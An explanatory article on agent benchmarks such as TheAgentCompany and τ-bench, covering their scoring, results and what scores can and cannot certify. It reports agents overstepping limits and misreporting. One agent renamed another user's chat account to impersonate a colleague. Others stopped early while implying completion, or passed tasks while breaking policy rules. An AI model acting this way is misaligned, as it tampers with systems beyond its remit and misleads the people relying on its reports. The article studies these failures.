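# Agent benchmarks such as TheAgentCompany and τ-bench: what they measure and what they cannot certify

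## What an agent benchmark is and what its score is taken to show

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. The system receives a goal and some software to work with, such as an airline's booking records or a company's file server. When it stops, a program or a second AI system checks whether it reached the goal. The score is the share of tasks that pass this check. Developers use the scores to compare their products, and buyers read them as a sign of what a product could do in their own offices. Two well-known examples from 2024 are τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which simulates a customer-service desk, and TheAgentCompany, which simulates a small software firm.

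### From language model to agent

The core of such a system is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot look up a booking or send an email on its own, so it uses tools, which are pieces of software that accept requests in a set format. The model writes each request, known as a tool call, inside its ordinary text output. Other software finds the request in the text, runs it, and returns the result to the model as more text. Wolfe's *Agent Evaluation* gives the example of reserving a restaurant table, where the model learns to write a correctly formed request to a booking service.

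An agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, describes an agent system as one that plans and acts by itself, and stresses that its actions change real-world systems.

The scaffold is the software around the model. It supplies the standing instructions and tools, keeps a memory of earlier steps, and stops the agent after a maximum number of steps. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. For testing purposes, the same model in a different scaffold is a different agent and may get a different score.

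### One task from start to finish

Suppose an agent's task is to help a customer who holds a ticket for Tuesday but wants to fly on Thursday. The environment, the simulated world in which the task takes place, consists of a database of flights, customers and bookings. The agent can access the database only through three tools, which look up a booking, search for flights and change a booking. It also has the airline's policy, the written rules it must follow. Under this policy, changing a saver ticket costs $50, and the agent must state any fee and get the customer's agreement before it changes anything.

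A second language model simulates the customer, following instructions the agent cannot see. These include the customer's name and booking number, a request to travel on Thursday, preferably in the morning, and a limit of $60 on what the customer will pay. The task writer must make these details specific enough that only one result is correct under the policy. In this case, the booking moves to the 7.40 flight on Thursday, the customer's card is charged $50, and everything else in the database stays the same.

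An episode is one run of the task. The simulated user asks to move the flight. The agent asks for the booking number, looks up the booking and sees that it is a saver ticket. It searches Thursday's flights and finds two, at 7.40 and 15.10. It asks which would suit, and the simulated user replies that mornings are better. The agent states the $50 fee and asks whether to go ahead. When the simulated user says yes, the agent calls the tool that changes the booking and reports that the change has been made. The simulated user then ends the conversation.

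A grader, which is a program or a language model, then decides whether the agent completed the task. For a flight change, a short program is enough. It compares the database as the agent left it with the one correct end state, and scores the episode 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The agent could have asked its questions in a different order and still earned a 1. It would earn a 0 if it booked the 15.10 flight, or if it announced the change but never called the tool. Anthropic also uses a flight booking to draw this distinction between the transcript, which is the complete record of what the agent wrote and did, and the outcome, which is whether the database holds a reservation.

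Both language models word their messages a little differently each time, so the same agent can score 1 on one run of a task and 0 on another. Evaluators therefore often run each task several times and average the results.

Benchmarks of office work also need a simulated colleague, which is a language model that plays a co-worker the agent can message, such as the accountant who knows which of two budget files is current. Office tasks also tend to produce work that a program cannot compare with a single correct answer, such as a written summary. A language model with a marking scheme may grade this work instead. Anthropic says that graders written as code are fast and repeatable but can fail good work that departs from the expected pattern. It says that language models handle open-ended work better, but their verdicts can vary and someone has to check them against human judgement.

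### From single questions to simulated workplaces

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces machine-learning benchmarks to the late 1980s. After decades of grand promises from the researchers it funded, the US defence research agency DARPA began to judge them on concrete problems with public training data and unseen test data. Early language models were usually tested in a similar way, with one question, one response and one mark. In 2023, applications such as AutoGPT set language models to pursue goals by themselves, and researchers had no standard way to test them. That year, Liu, Yu and colleagues introduced *AgentBench*, which has eight interactive environments, including a computer's command line, a database, a card game and an online shop. *From Language to Action* (2025), a review of the field, explains that the change was needed because static language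 tests do not capture systems that pursue goals over many steps. Most of the new tests still gave the agent all its information at the start. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) objected in *τ-bench* that a service-desk agent has to get the facts from a customer and obey the rules of the business, and they built a benchmark that tests both. Later that year, *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) added co-workers and ordinary office software.

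### Three claims that rest on one score

Suppose one agent scores 80% on a set of flight-desk tasks and another scores 70%. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking three questions about any such result: what exactly someone claims, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. The claims people base on agent benchmarks vary a great deal, so it helps to name the main ones.

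The most modest claim is that one agent beat another on these tasks, which stays close to what the evaluators observed. Even this claim depends on how broadly "these tasks" is defined. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, on the statistics of evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the fixed list of items, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider universe of similar items. An estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the designers could have written a different list. Two systems may therefore differ clearly on the list while the evidence leaves open which is better on similar tasks.

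Claiming that an agent can do a kind of work goes further than reporting its score. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) asks evaluators to decide at the outset whether their claim concerns a criterion, which they can measure directly, or a construct, a broader quality that they infer from measurements. Completing 80 of these 100 tasks is a criterion, while being able to serve airline customers under written rules is a construct.

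Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing from the theory of psychological testing, hold that validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a test, and that a measurement supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions. To conclude from a score that an agent has some ability, one must assume that the tasks capture the essentials of the work and represent its variety, and that the scoring rule reflects good performance. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cautions that a score of 82% does not by itself show that an agent has 82% of the intended capability. Rankings can be more reliable than the scores themselves. For ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs label photographs, Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that the order of the models carries over to image classification in general, but they advise caution about the error rates.

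Adding more tasks of the same sort does not necessarily help. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits both the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if examined before some future date and blue if examined only after it. The observations cannot determine which description to extend to the next stone. Similarly, at the flight desk, 80 passes out of 100 fit both "serves airline customers well" and "handles short requests from patient customers whose records are in order". Both descriptions fit the results on every task in the benchmark, but only the first implies that the agent would serve an angry caller with three overlapping bookings well.

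The most demanding claim is that an agent is fit for a particular use, such as working on a specific airline's service desk with that airline's systems and callers. Only this claim is one of certification, which means stating, on adequate grounds, that a named system meets stated requirements under stated conditions of use. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) takes aviation as its model. Before an aircraft system enters service, it must meet reliability targets set according to the consequences of failure.

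A manager who picks the top agent from a public ranking and connects it to live bookings has accepted such a claim, even if nobody used the word "certify". Benchmark results do reach people in that position. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST expects sound evaluation to inform purchasing decisions, but concedes that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. The workplace where an agent is deployed also has requirements that a general test may lack. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Lo and colleagues, 2025) lists several that research often overlooks, such as limits on which data each employee may see, guarantees of reliability, and compliance with regulations.

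Reynolds suggests describing a test and a use under the same five headings to see how much they differ. For the invented flight desk, the descriptions might look like this.

| | The benchmark | The airline's desk |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A model in the researchers' scaffold | The model in the airline's scaffold, with staff who take over difficult cases |
| Population of cases | 100 written tasks | Whatever customers bring |
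| Conditions | A small database, one fixed policy, a simulated user | The live booking system, rules that change, real people |
| Outcome | The database matches the correct end state | The customer flies as agreed and pays the right amount |
| Period | The week of the test | The next six months, software updates included |

The phrase "airline customer service" describes both columns, and no row is the same.

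### The inferences in between

An argument that starts from "this agent beat that one on these tasks" and ends at "this agent is fit for use here" needs five further inferences:

- The grading is right, so that a 1 means the agent did the task properly and a 0 means it did not.
- Success repeats, so that an agent which completes a task once will complete it again for the next customer with the same request.
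- Simulated people resemble real ones in the ways that affect whether the agent succeeds.
- The result carries over to another workplace, with different software, rules and cases.
- Failures are rare enough, and mild enough when they happen, for the organisation to accept them.

Each of these can be false without changing the score. In the flight task, an agent that charged the $50 without asking would leave the same database as one that asked first, and both would score 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for good service.

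Averaging hides other differences. An agent that always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 has the same score as one that completes every task on four attempts out of five. An airline could avoid giving the first agent the 20 tasks it always fails, but it couldn't prevent the second agent's failures this way. An average also doesn't reflect how bad a failure was. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a success rate counts a harmless formatting error the same as deleting files.

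Good evidence for each inference separately is not enough, because the inferences also have to fit together. Reynolds shows this with a hypothetical law firm. In one study, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the source materials. In another, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. Both figures may be accurate, and the finished memos may still be poor. If the tool misses a decisive court case on one request in five, and the lawyers' procedure does not include a search for missing cases, a fifth of the memos go out with a serious defect. Neither study measured omissions, so the firm cannot estimate how often they occur by multiplying the two percentages.

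A subtler failure can occur even when two studies measure the same thing on the same cases. If higher-scoring systems make fewer but more plausible mistakes, reviewers' average catch rate across all systems will overstate how well review protects against the errors of the best system, which is the one a buyer would choose. A firm can avoid much of this problem by measuring defects in its own finished work. In Reynolds's terms, that local study replaces the inference from the benchmark. It can support a decision about the firm's own workflow, but it adds no support for the wider claim of ability.

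## Completing office tasks in a simulated company

Xu and colleagues, a team centred on Carnegie Mellon University, built TheAgentCompany in response to a dispute about automating office work. Some forecasters expected AI to be able to automate most human labour within a couple of years. Sceptics replied that language models cannot truly reason, or that they would affect only a small part of the job market. The researchers attributed part of the disagreement to a lack of objective tests. They invented a software start-up with staff, files and internal websites, and wrote 175 tasks for an agent to do there as an employee would.

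### The company and its staff

The agent works on a sandboxed computer, one sealed off from the researchers' other machines, which stands in for an employee's laptop. It has a web browser, a code editor and a command line. Through the browser the agent reaches four internal websites:

- GitLab holds the company's code and its technical wiki.
- ownCloud stores shared documents and lets staff edit them, much as Google Drive does.
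- Plane tracks projects, including which issues are open and who is responsible for each.
- RocketChat carries messages between staff, like Slack.

All four are real open-source programs. A research group can host them on its own machines and reset them to the same starting data, so two teams that test different agents a year apart can use the same simulated company. They could not do this with a commercial website that changes without notice. Some of the data is also real, since the fictional firm's products include existing open-source projects such as the databases JanusGraph and RisingWave, and the researchers loaded the websites with material from real software projects. They wrote the rest, drawing on their experience of corporate jobs.

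The staff list includes 17 simulated colleagues, each with a role, a set of responsibilities and a project. For example, David Wong is the finance director and Chen Xinyi manages human resources. The agent is also listed, with "All" as both its role and its responsibilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, plays every colleague, whichever model is under test.

In one task, the agent has to arrange a meeting between two employees. Emily Zhou is free on Wednesday and Thursday and Liu Qiang only on Thursday, so the agent must message both, find the common day and get them to agree on a time. In another, it has to collect equipment requests, work out that they exceed the department's budget, and negotiate a smaller order. Such tasks test whether an agent asks for what it needs, but not how closely the replies it receives resemble those of real co-workers.

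### Where the tasks came from

Xu and colleagues used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and their tasks, to choose which kinds of work to include. They looked for occupations with many workers, then estimated the total value of each by multiplying the number of workers by the median salary. General managers, registered nurses, software developers and financial managers all ranked high. The researchers excluded jobs that require extensive physical work, such as nursing, and settled on a software company because such a company also employs managers, accountants and administrators.

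This procedure selected only the occupations. The tasks came from O*NET's task lists, the authors' knowledge of the jobs, and brainstorming with language models. The authors favoured concrete tasks with clear criteria for success. The 175 tasks are therefore not a random sample of what people in these occupations do, and an agent's completion rate does not estimate the share of a working week it could take over.

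Twenty people, among them computer science students, software engineers and project managers, spent about 3,000 hours over more than two months on the benchmark, an average of 17 hours per task including work on the shared environment. For each task they wrote the instructions, loaded the necessary data and programmed the grader. They also had to supply screenshots showing that a correct solution would get full marks. Other members of the team reviewed the code, and someone who had not written the tasks compared the points given for different steps.

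Ten working software engineers contributed to the 69 software tasks, but only two senior human-resources and administrative professionals helped with all 56 tasks in administration, human resources and finance. If those two people's offices were unusual, nearly a third of the benchmark's tasks could be unusual in the same way.

### Checkpoints and partial credit

Xu and colleagues divided each task into checkpoints, intermediate results worth a stated number of points, because grading only the end result would hide most of what happens in a long task. One finance task asks the agent to fill in part of a US tax form for research credits. The agent earns 5 points for getting all 16 answers right and 3 points for asking David Wong, the finance director, about two ambiguous questions. An agent that guessed the ambiguous answers correctly without asking him would still lose the 3 points, because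 consulting the right person is part of the task.

Most graders are short programs that inspect files, websites, chat messages or the record of the agent's actions. In 51 tasks, a language model also helps with grading, usually after a keyword search has proved inconclusive. If a grader misjudges an intermediate step but the final product is sound, the scoring system can override the checkpoint and give full credit.

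The benchmark reports two main figures. Full completion, written S_full, is 1 for a task if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. The partial completion score is

S_partial = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × S_full

Half the credit depends on progress, and the agent gets the other half only by finishing. The paper illustrates this with a task in project management. The agent must close a sprint, a short period for which a software team plans its work, on the RisingWave project:

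| Step | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Move unfinished issues to the next sprint in Plane | 2 | 2 |
| Notify the people responsible on RocketChat | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the code from GitLab and measure how much of it the tests cover | 2 | 1 |
| Write a report and share it on ownCloud | 2 | 0 |
| Revise the report after the project manager's comments | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 4 |

The agent copied the code but could not run the coverage program, and it did not complete the later steps. It earned 4 of 8 points without finishing the task, so its score is 0.5 × 4/8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25.

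Under this formula, a failed task always scores below 0.5, however close the agent came. For example, an agent that earned 7 of 8 points on one task received a published score of 0.44, which is half of 7/8, rounded. A developer adapting Xu and colleagues' benchmark for Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, saw this score and suspected an error in the leaderboard.

Readers can also use the formula to work out how far agents got on the tasks they failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that Xu and colleagues tested in 2025, fully completed 30.3% of tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. Doubling the score and subtracting the completion rate gives the average share of points earned, about 48%. Completed tasks account for 30 of those percentage points. The other 18 come from the 70% of tasks the agent failed, so it earned about a quarter of the points on those tasks on average. Most of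 these failures needed much more than one correction.

### What agents completed in 2024 and 2025

In the first version of the paper, from December 2024, the best agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold designed mainly for programming. OpenHands lets the model act by writing commands, Python code and browser actions. This agent fully completed 24.0% of the tasks and scored 34.4%, averaging 29 steps and $6.34 per task.

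The others were far behind, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash completing 11.4% of tasks and OpenAI's GPT-4o 8.6%. Gemini averaged 40 steps, partly because it got stuck in loops or explored the websites aimlessly, though it cost only 79 cents a task. GPT-4o averaged fewer than 15 steps, and it seemed to the researchers to be better at giving up early on tasks beyond its ability.

A revised version in 2025 added newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, running in a later release of OpenHands, raised the full completion rate to 30.3% (53 of the 175 tasks). It took about 27 steps and cost about $4 per task. The gains varied by type of work.

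| Type of work | Tasks | Full completion, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Full completion, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 69 | 30.4% | 37.7% |
| Human resources | 29 | 24.1% | 34.5% |
| Project management | 28 | 35.7% | 39.3% |
| Administration | 15 | 0% | 13.3% |
| Data science | 14 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Finance | 12 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Other | 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| All | 175 | 24.0% | 30.3% |

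Agents did much better at software engineering than at filling in forms or assembling a spreadsheet, even though people usually need more training for software engineering. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers of language models have concentrated on programming, which has well-known benchmarks for measuring progress and plenty of code online to train on. Companies keep their administrative and financial records private, so models have been trained on fewer examples of that work. The clerical tasks also require reading scanned images, gathering details from several people and completing tedious steps in complicated software.

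The explanation is plausible, but the table only partly supports it. Human-resources tasks are clerical too, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed them almost as often as software tasks. The smallest categories also provide very little evidence, since the 8.3% in finance is one task out of 12.

Some of the apparent weakness at office work may also come from difficulty operating one web-based office suite, ownCloud. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 41.2% of the tasks that use Plane, 33.8% of those that use GitLab and 29.1% of those that use RocketChat, but only 12.9% of those that use ownCloud. (Many tasks use more than one site.) The Inspect Evals adaptation of Xu and colleagues' benchmark lists 34 tasks that need ownCloud and no other company website. They include nine of the 14 data-science tasks and five of the 12 finance tasks, but only three of the 69 software tasks.

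### How the agents failed

Many failures would look odd in a human employee. Agents got stuck on a welcome window in ownCloud with a prompt to install the mobile app, which a person would close without thinking. In another task, the agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next. The colleague recommended Chen Xinyi, but the agent treated the task as finished without ever contacting her.

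In the most troubling case, the agent needed to ask a particular colleague a question on RocketChat but could not find the right account, so it gave another user's account that colleague's name. Xu and colleagues describe this as a shortcut that skips the hard part of the task. In a real firm, the agent would also have tampered with someone's identity on the company's messaging system, which is worse than leaving a question unanswered. The completion score, like any plain success rate, does not distinguish between these two failures.

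More capable scaffolds still failed in ordinary ways. In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, Soni, Li and colleagues (2025) read through the records of an improved version of OpenHands. In one task, the agent had to find a survey of employees' favourite drinks on ownCloud and tell the human-resources manager the three most popular. It went into a loop and never found the file. In another, it had to copy every issue marked "in progress" from Plane to GitLab, but it stopped after copying some of them. Stopping early matters because the person who assigned the work may take the agent's last message to mean the work is done.

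### The limits Xu and colleagues set on their results

Xu and colleagues concede that their tasks are on the straightforward side, because a program has to be able to check the result. The benchmark leaves out open-ended work such as thinking up a new product or designing a system's architecture. These limits suggest that agents would have done worse on a fuller range of the firm's work. Most of the benchmark's content also came from the introspection of people who knew these workplaces. Xu and colleagues accept that real company work may differ, and the direction of any resulting error is unknown.

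The benchmark also has no human baseline. People completed all the tasks to make sure they were feasible, but the team did not measure how often a typical professional would succeed or how long it would take. A single task can take a person from ten minutes to several hours, and recruiting enough qualified people was too expensive. A score of 30% therefore does not mean "30% as good as an employee", since professionals given the same instructions and graded the same way might also miss checkpoints.

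TheAgentCompany does not cover the full list of tasks in any occupation, and its paper warns readers against using the benchmark alone to judge whether a job is in danger of full automation. According to the paper, the results can give some insight into which tasks within a job AI might speed up. Even that narrower use needs care for departments with only a dozen tasks.

The 2025 paper tested only two scaffolds, OpenHands and OWL RolePlay, which divides the work among several cooperating agents. OWL RolePlay completed 4.0% of the tasks using GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3-mini, while OpenHands completed 8.6% using GPT-4o alone. With so few scaffolds, the experiments could not show how much of an agent's failure came from its model and how much from the software around it.

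### What better scaffolds added

In June 2025, Soni and colleagues reported results for OpenHands-Versa, a scaffold that adds several general-purpose features to OpenHands. The model sees screenshots of web pages with numbered buttons and links, whereas the original browser tool gave it only text. It can also search the web directly and open more kinds of files. Every ten steps, the scaffold prompts it to summarize its progress and make a plan. With the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands completed 26.3% of the tasks and OpenHands-Versa 30.9%, a difference of eight tasks. With the newer Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands-Versa completed only four more.

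The highest of these results came in October 2025, when *Learning on the Job* reported that a scaffold called MUSE fully completed 41.1% of the tasks running Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In MUSE, one agent plans and carries out the work and a second checks each part of it. The checking agent can open the files and websites itself, so it does not have to rely on the first agent's report. When a part succeeds, MUSE saves the method as a written procedure for later use.

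| Date | Model | Scaffold | Full completion | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenHands 0.14.2 | 24.0% | 34.4% | Xu and colleagues |
| June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenHands 0.28.1 | 26.3% | 36.4% | Soni and colleagues |
| June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenHands-Versa | 30.9% | 40.2% | Soni and colleagues |
| June 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenHands-Versa | 33.1% | 43.2% | Soni and colleagues |
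| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenHands 0.28.1 | 30.3% | 39.3% | Xu and colleagues |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MUSE | 41.1% | 51.8% | *Learning on the Job* |

The last row is not quite comparable with the others. Before the full test, MUSE had worked through 18 of the 175 tasks three times and kept its notes. Even if it passed all 18, it must also have passed 54 of the remaining 157, or 34%, so practice on the test tasks cannot explain the whole result. But 34% would put it only slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4. The experiment also used GPT-4o instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to play the colleagues, so the simulated company differed as well as the agent.

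The researchers also tested whether the notes helped on unfamiliar work. On 12 difficult tasks outside the practice set, MUSE scored 23.7% without its notes and 33.4% with them. This is better evidence of learning, because the scaffold and model stayed the same. The test also resembles how a firm might use an agent, letting it gain experience of the firm's systems over months. The comparison with older agents on those 12 tasks is less informative, because the researchers had selected tasks on which strong models scored little or nothing.

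*Towards Self-Evolving Agents* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published at a conference in July 2026, still presented MUSE's score of 51.8% as the best on the benchmark. No one appears to have published a full run of the original 175 tasks with a leading 2026 model. The familiar scores of 24% and 30% are therefore out of date and are not an upper limit on what current agents can do.

The Inspect Evals adaptation includes a run from May 2026, but it covers only the 34 ownCloud tasks and uses a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. That agent fully passed four tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands-Versa had passed five of the same 34 in 2025, and only one task was passed by both. Because the two runs differed in model, scaffold and some details of grading, comparing them cannot show whether agents had improved. The adaptation's developers also found graders that rejected correct answers over minor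 formatting or required results the instructions never mentioned.

### Replacing the browser with direct tools

If agents often fail because they cannot operate a website, one remedy is to let them bypass it. Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *TheMCPCompany*, rebuilt the simulated firm around the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to tools. The agent can call a tool to perform an operation instead of finding and clicking a button on a GitLab page. The researchers, from Brown University and Microsoft, made more than 18,000 such tools.

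No model can usefully read 18,000 tool descriptions before each task, so the agent starts with two tools, one that searches the collection and one that runs the tools it finds. The researchers also marked the tools needed for each task and gave them directly to some agents, to separate the difficulty of finding a tool from the difficulty of using it.

In a comparison of six language models on tasks adapted from TheAgentCompany, agents that received the right tools scored on average 13.79 points higher than agents using a text-based browser and cost $2.29 less per task. Agents that had to search for their tools scored 5.39 points higher than the browser agents and cost $2.06 less. Smaller models lost much of the benefit because they could not find the right tools, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did almost as well when it searched for tools as when it was given them.

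These gains suggest that the original scores partly measured skill at using web pages. For ownCloud, the researchers provided just 11 tools for basic operations such as downloading and uploading files. Agents could download a spreadsheet, edit it with Python and upload it again without using the online office suite, where many of them had failed. A company that gives agents such tools could therefore see a higher completion rate than one that gives them only a browser, even with the same model and tasks. But the researchers also had to adjust the instructions and graders, so scores from TheMCPCompany do not belong in the same ranking as the original ones.

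Agents with direct tools still failed at harder problems. The researchers added 17 tasks on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Ten ask for a single action, such as deleting a named resource. The other seven set a broader goal, such as repairing a broken web application whose database, password store and code are in separate parts of Azure. Even the most capable models of the time failed almost completely on these seven. They misidentified the fault, gave up after trying one fix, or carried out only part of a repair. Seven tasks are too few for a precise estimate of ability, but the results suggest that a benchmark of straightforward tasks can easily overstate what an agent can do.

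### From separate tasks to a continuing company

Each task in TheAgentCompany begins from its own prepared state, so what an agent does in one task has no effect on the next. *WorkWorlds* (2026) criticises this design and adds that the simulated firm contains only the systems and data its tasks require. Real companies have years of records, and different employees see different parts of them. An agent in TheAgentCompany never has to work out which of several old decisions still applies, or deal with the consequences of a mistake it made in an earlier task.

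Researchers have tried several ways to restore this continuity. *The Agent's First Day*, by Fu, Mei and colleagues, simulates a trainee who has to explore an unfamiliar workplace, schedule incoming tasks and learn from experience. *MiniCorp* (2026) describes other benchmarks in which an agent runs a business for a simulated month or year and is scored on the business's final net worth. These longer simulations are usually less detailed, with a single agent operating alone inside a small model of a business. *MiniCorp* places TheAgentCompany among the tests closest to the operation of a whole company. It calls the simulated colleagues "scripted", but a language model generates their replies from written profiles.

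Other recent benchmarks still use separate tasks but make them harder. AutomationBench, for example, has 600 business workflows across 47 simulated applications, and its designers planted misleading records in the data. *ShellBench* (2026) compares seven collections of professional tasks, including TheAgentCompany, and finds that only AutomationBench has a safety component.

For the leading models of 2026, the nearest results come from professional tasks outside any simulated company. Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a 43.5% success rate on a single attempt at APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers more recent models on 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9% in a scaffold called ALE-Claw, followed by Kimi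 3.1 Pro in Kimi Code and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, both at 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra in Codex at 42.6%. The ranking is weak evidence of which model is best, because only four tasks separate first place from fourth and each model ran in a different scaffold.

These percentages do not continue the trend from 24% to 41% on TheAgentCompany, because the tasks are different and were written to challenge much stronger agents. As in the older results, though, scores that give credit for partial success are much higher than the share of tasks fully passed. Gemini 4 Carbon averages 77.4% on Agents' Last Exam with partial credit, but fully passes fewer than half the tasks. An employer who assigned it such work would often get back something substantial that still failed at least one requirement, and someone would have to find out which.

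## Serving a customer under written rules

τ-bench, whose name comes from "tool-agent-user", tests agents that serve customers under a business's rules. The customer explains the problem bit by bit, and the rules may forbid what the customer wants. In TheAgentCompany, an agent usually gets its whole assignment at the start and works for one employer. Yao and colleagues, who designed τ-bench, work at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. They used Sierra's experience with live agents to decide what to test, including whether an agent succeeds consistently.

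The benchmark simulates two businesses, an online shop and an airline.

| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 115 | 50 |
| Customers on file | 500 | 500 |
| Other records | 50 products, 1,000 orders | 300 flights, 2,000 reservations |
| Tools that change the database | 7 | 6 |
| Other tools, such as those that look up a customer | 8 | 7 |

### What the agent and the customer can see

Neither the agent nor the simulated user can see the database directly. The agent accesses it through tools. To return goods, for example, the agent must call a tool with the order number, a list of items and the payment method for the refund.

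The agent's standing instructions contain the policy, and the tools enforce some of its rules. If the agent tries to charge a card that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error and nothing changes. The agent must follow other rules without a check from the tools. For example, the number of free bags varies with the customer's membership level and cabin, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. Yao and colleagues compare this freedom to that of human staff.

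GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions hidden from the agent. The simulated customer sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls, and it ends the episode by writing a stop marker. The agent may take at most 30 actions, counting both tool calls and messages.

In one airline task, the customer asks for something the rules forbid. Mia Li wants to change the destination of her most recent booking from Los Angeles to San Francisco, but she has a basic-economy ticket. The policy forbids changes to those tickets but lets customers cancel them within 24 hours of booking, and she booked 21 hours ago. The agent should therefore refuse the change but offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one. To work this out, it has to look up the reservation, combine the two rules and check the time.

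Yao and colleagues describe each task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting step by step without seeing the whole situation, which here consists of the database and the customer. The database is deterministic, so the same tool call on the same records always has the same effect. The customer can respond differently each time, so the conversation varies between runs of a task even though every run starts with the same records and request.

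### Why only one final database can be correct

Because the conversation varies, Yao and colleagues graded the final state of the database and ignored most of what the agent and customer wrote.

This works only if each task has a single correct final state, so the task writer has to settle every choice that could affect the records. If the simulated user's instructions don't specify a payment method, the user might name a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next. The agent could do as it was told both times, but the two databases would differ and the grader would fail one of the runs.

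The researchers removed such ambiguities by trial and error. They drafted the customer's instructions, ran the task with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, read the transcript, tightened the wording and tried again. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked those where the agent rarely or never succeeded, since a low success rate can come from a faulty task as well as a hard one. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one model may have introduced some bias. An ambiguity that never came up in GPT-4 Turbo's conversations could still cause an agent with a different style to fail.

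### Returning Mei Davis's water bottle

In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available. If the shop will do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and wants to know how much each would save. Her instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and very brief.

The shop's policy allows either one return or one exchange on a delivered order, but not both, so the agent must compare the two options. Returning the bottle would refund Mei its full price of $54.04, while exchanging the other two items would save her $41.64. The return is better by $12.40, so the only correct change to the database is to return that bottle from that order and refund her credit card.

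The score for an episode, called the reward, is

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor, r_action, is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one and 0 otherwise. The second, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires and 0 otherwise. For Mei's task, a program searches the messages for "54.04" and "41.64". The factors are multiplied, so the agent scores 1 only if both factors are 1. In tasks where the customer asks for no such information, the score depends only on the database.

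Many different conversations would receive a score of 1. The agent could explain the one-transaction rule immediately or only after calculating the prices. It could look up chairs before beds, check products that turn out not to matter, and give the two figures together or several messages apart. The table shows how four possible episodes would score.

| What the agent does | r_action | r_output | r |
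|---|---|---|---|
| States both figures, gets Mei's agreement and returns the bottle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the bottle but mentions only $54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| States both figures but exchanges the bed and chair | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| States both figures and returns the bottle without asking first | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The search for figures is crude. An agent would fail if it told Mei the exchange would save "about $42", but it would pass if it matched the two amounts to the wrong options, as long as it still returned the bottle.

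### Rules the reward does not check

The last row of the table shows a breach of policy, because the agent must get the customer's explicit confirmation before making a return. Yao and colleagues use this case as their example of a run that passes without providing good service, but defend the reward as quick to compute, faithful, and already hard enough for the models of the time.

τ-bench's reward reflects a broken rule only if the violation changes the database or removes a required figure from the agent's messages. An agent can therefore misquote the refund policy, or invent a detail the customer never asked about, without lowering its reward.

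Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) later measured how often this happens. In *Beyond Task Completion*, they tested three newer models on τ-bench and had GPT-5 read the transcripts. GPT-5 checked whether the agent's actions obeyed the policy, whether its statements about rules, data and its own actions were true, and whether it respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. The researchers then recalculated the success rates, counting a pass only if the agent met all these requirements.

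| Model | Retail, original reward | Retail, all requirements | Airline, original reward | Airline, all requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the passes, depending on the model and the business, involved at least one rule violation. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher published score than Kimi-K2-Thinking but broke more rules, and it lost that lead under the stricter count.

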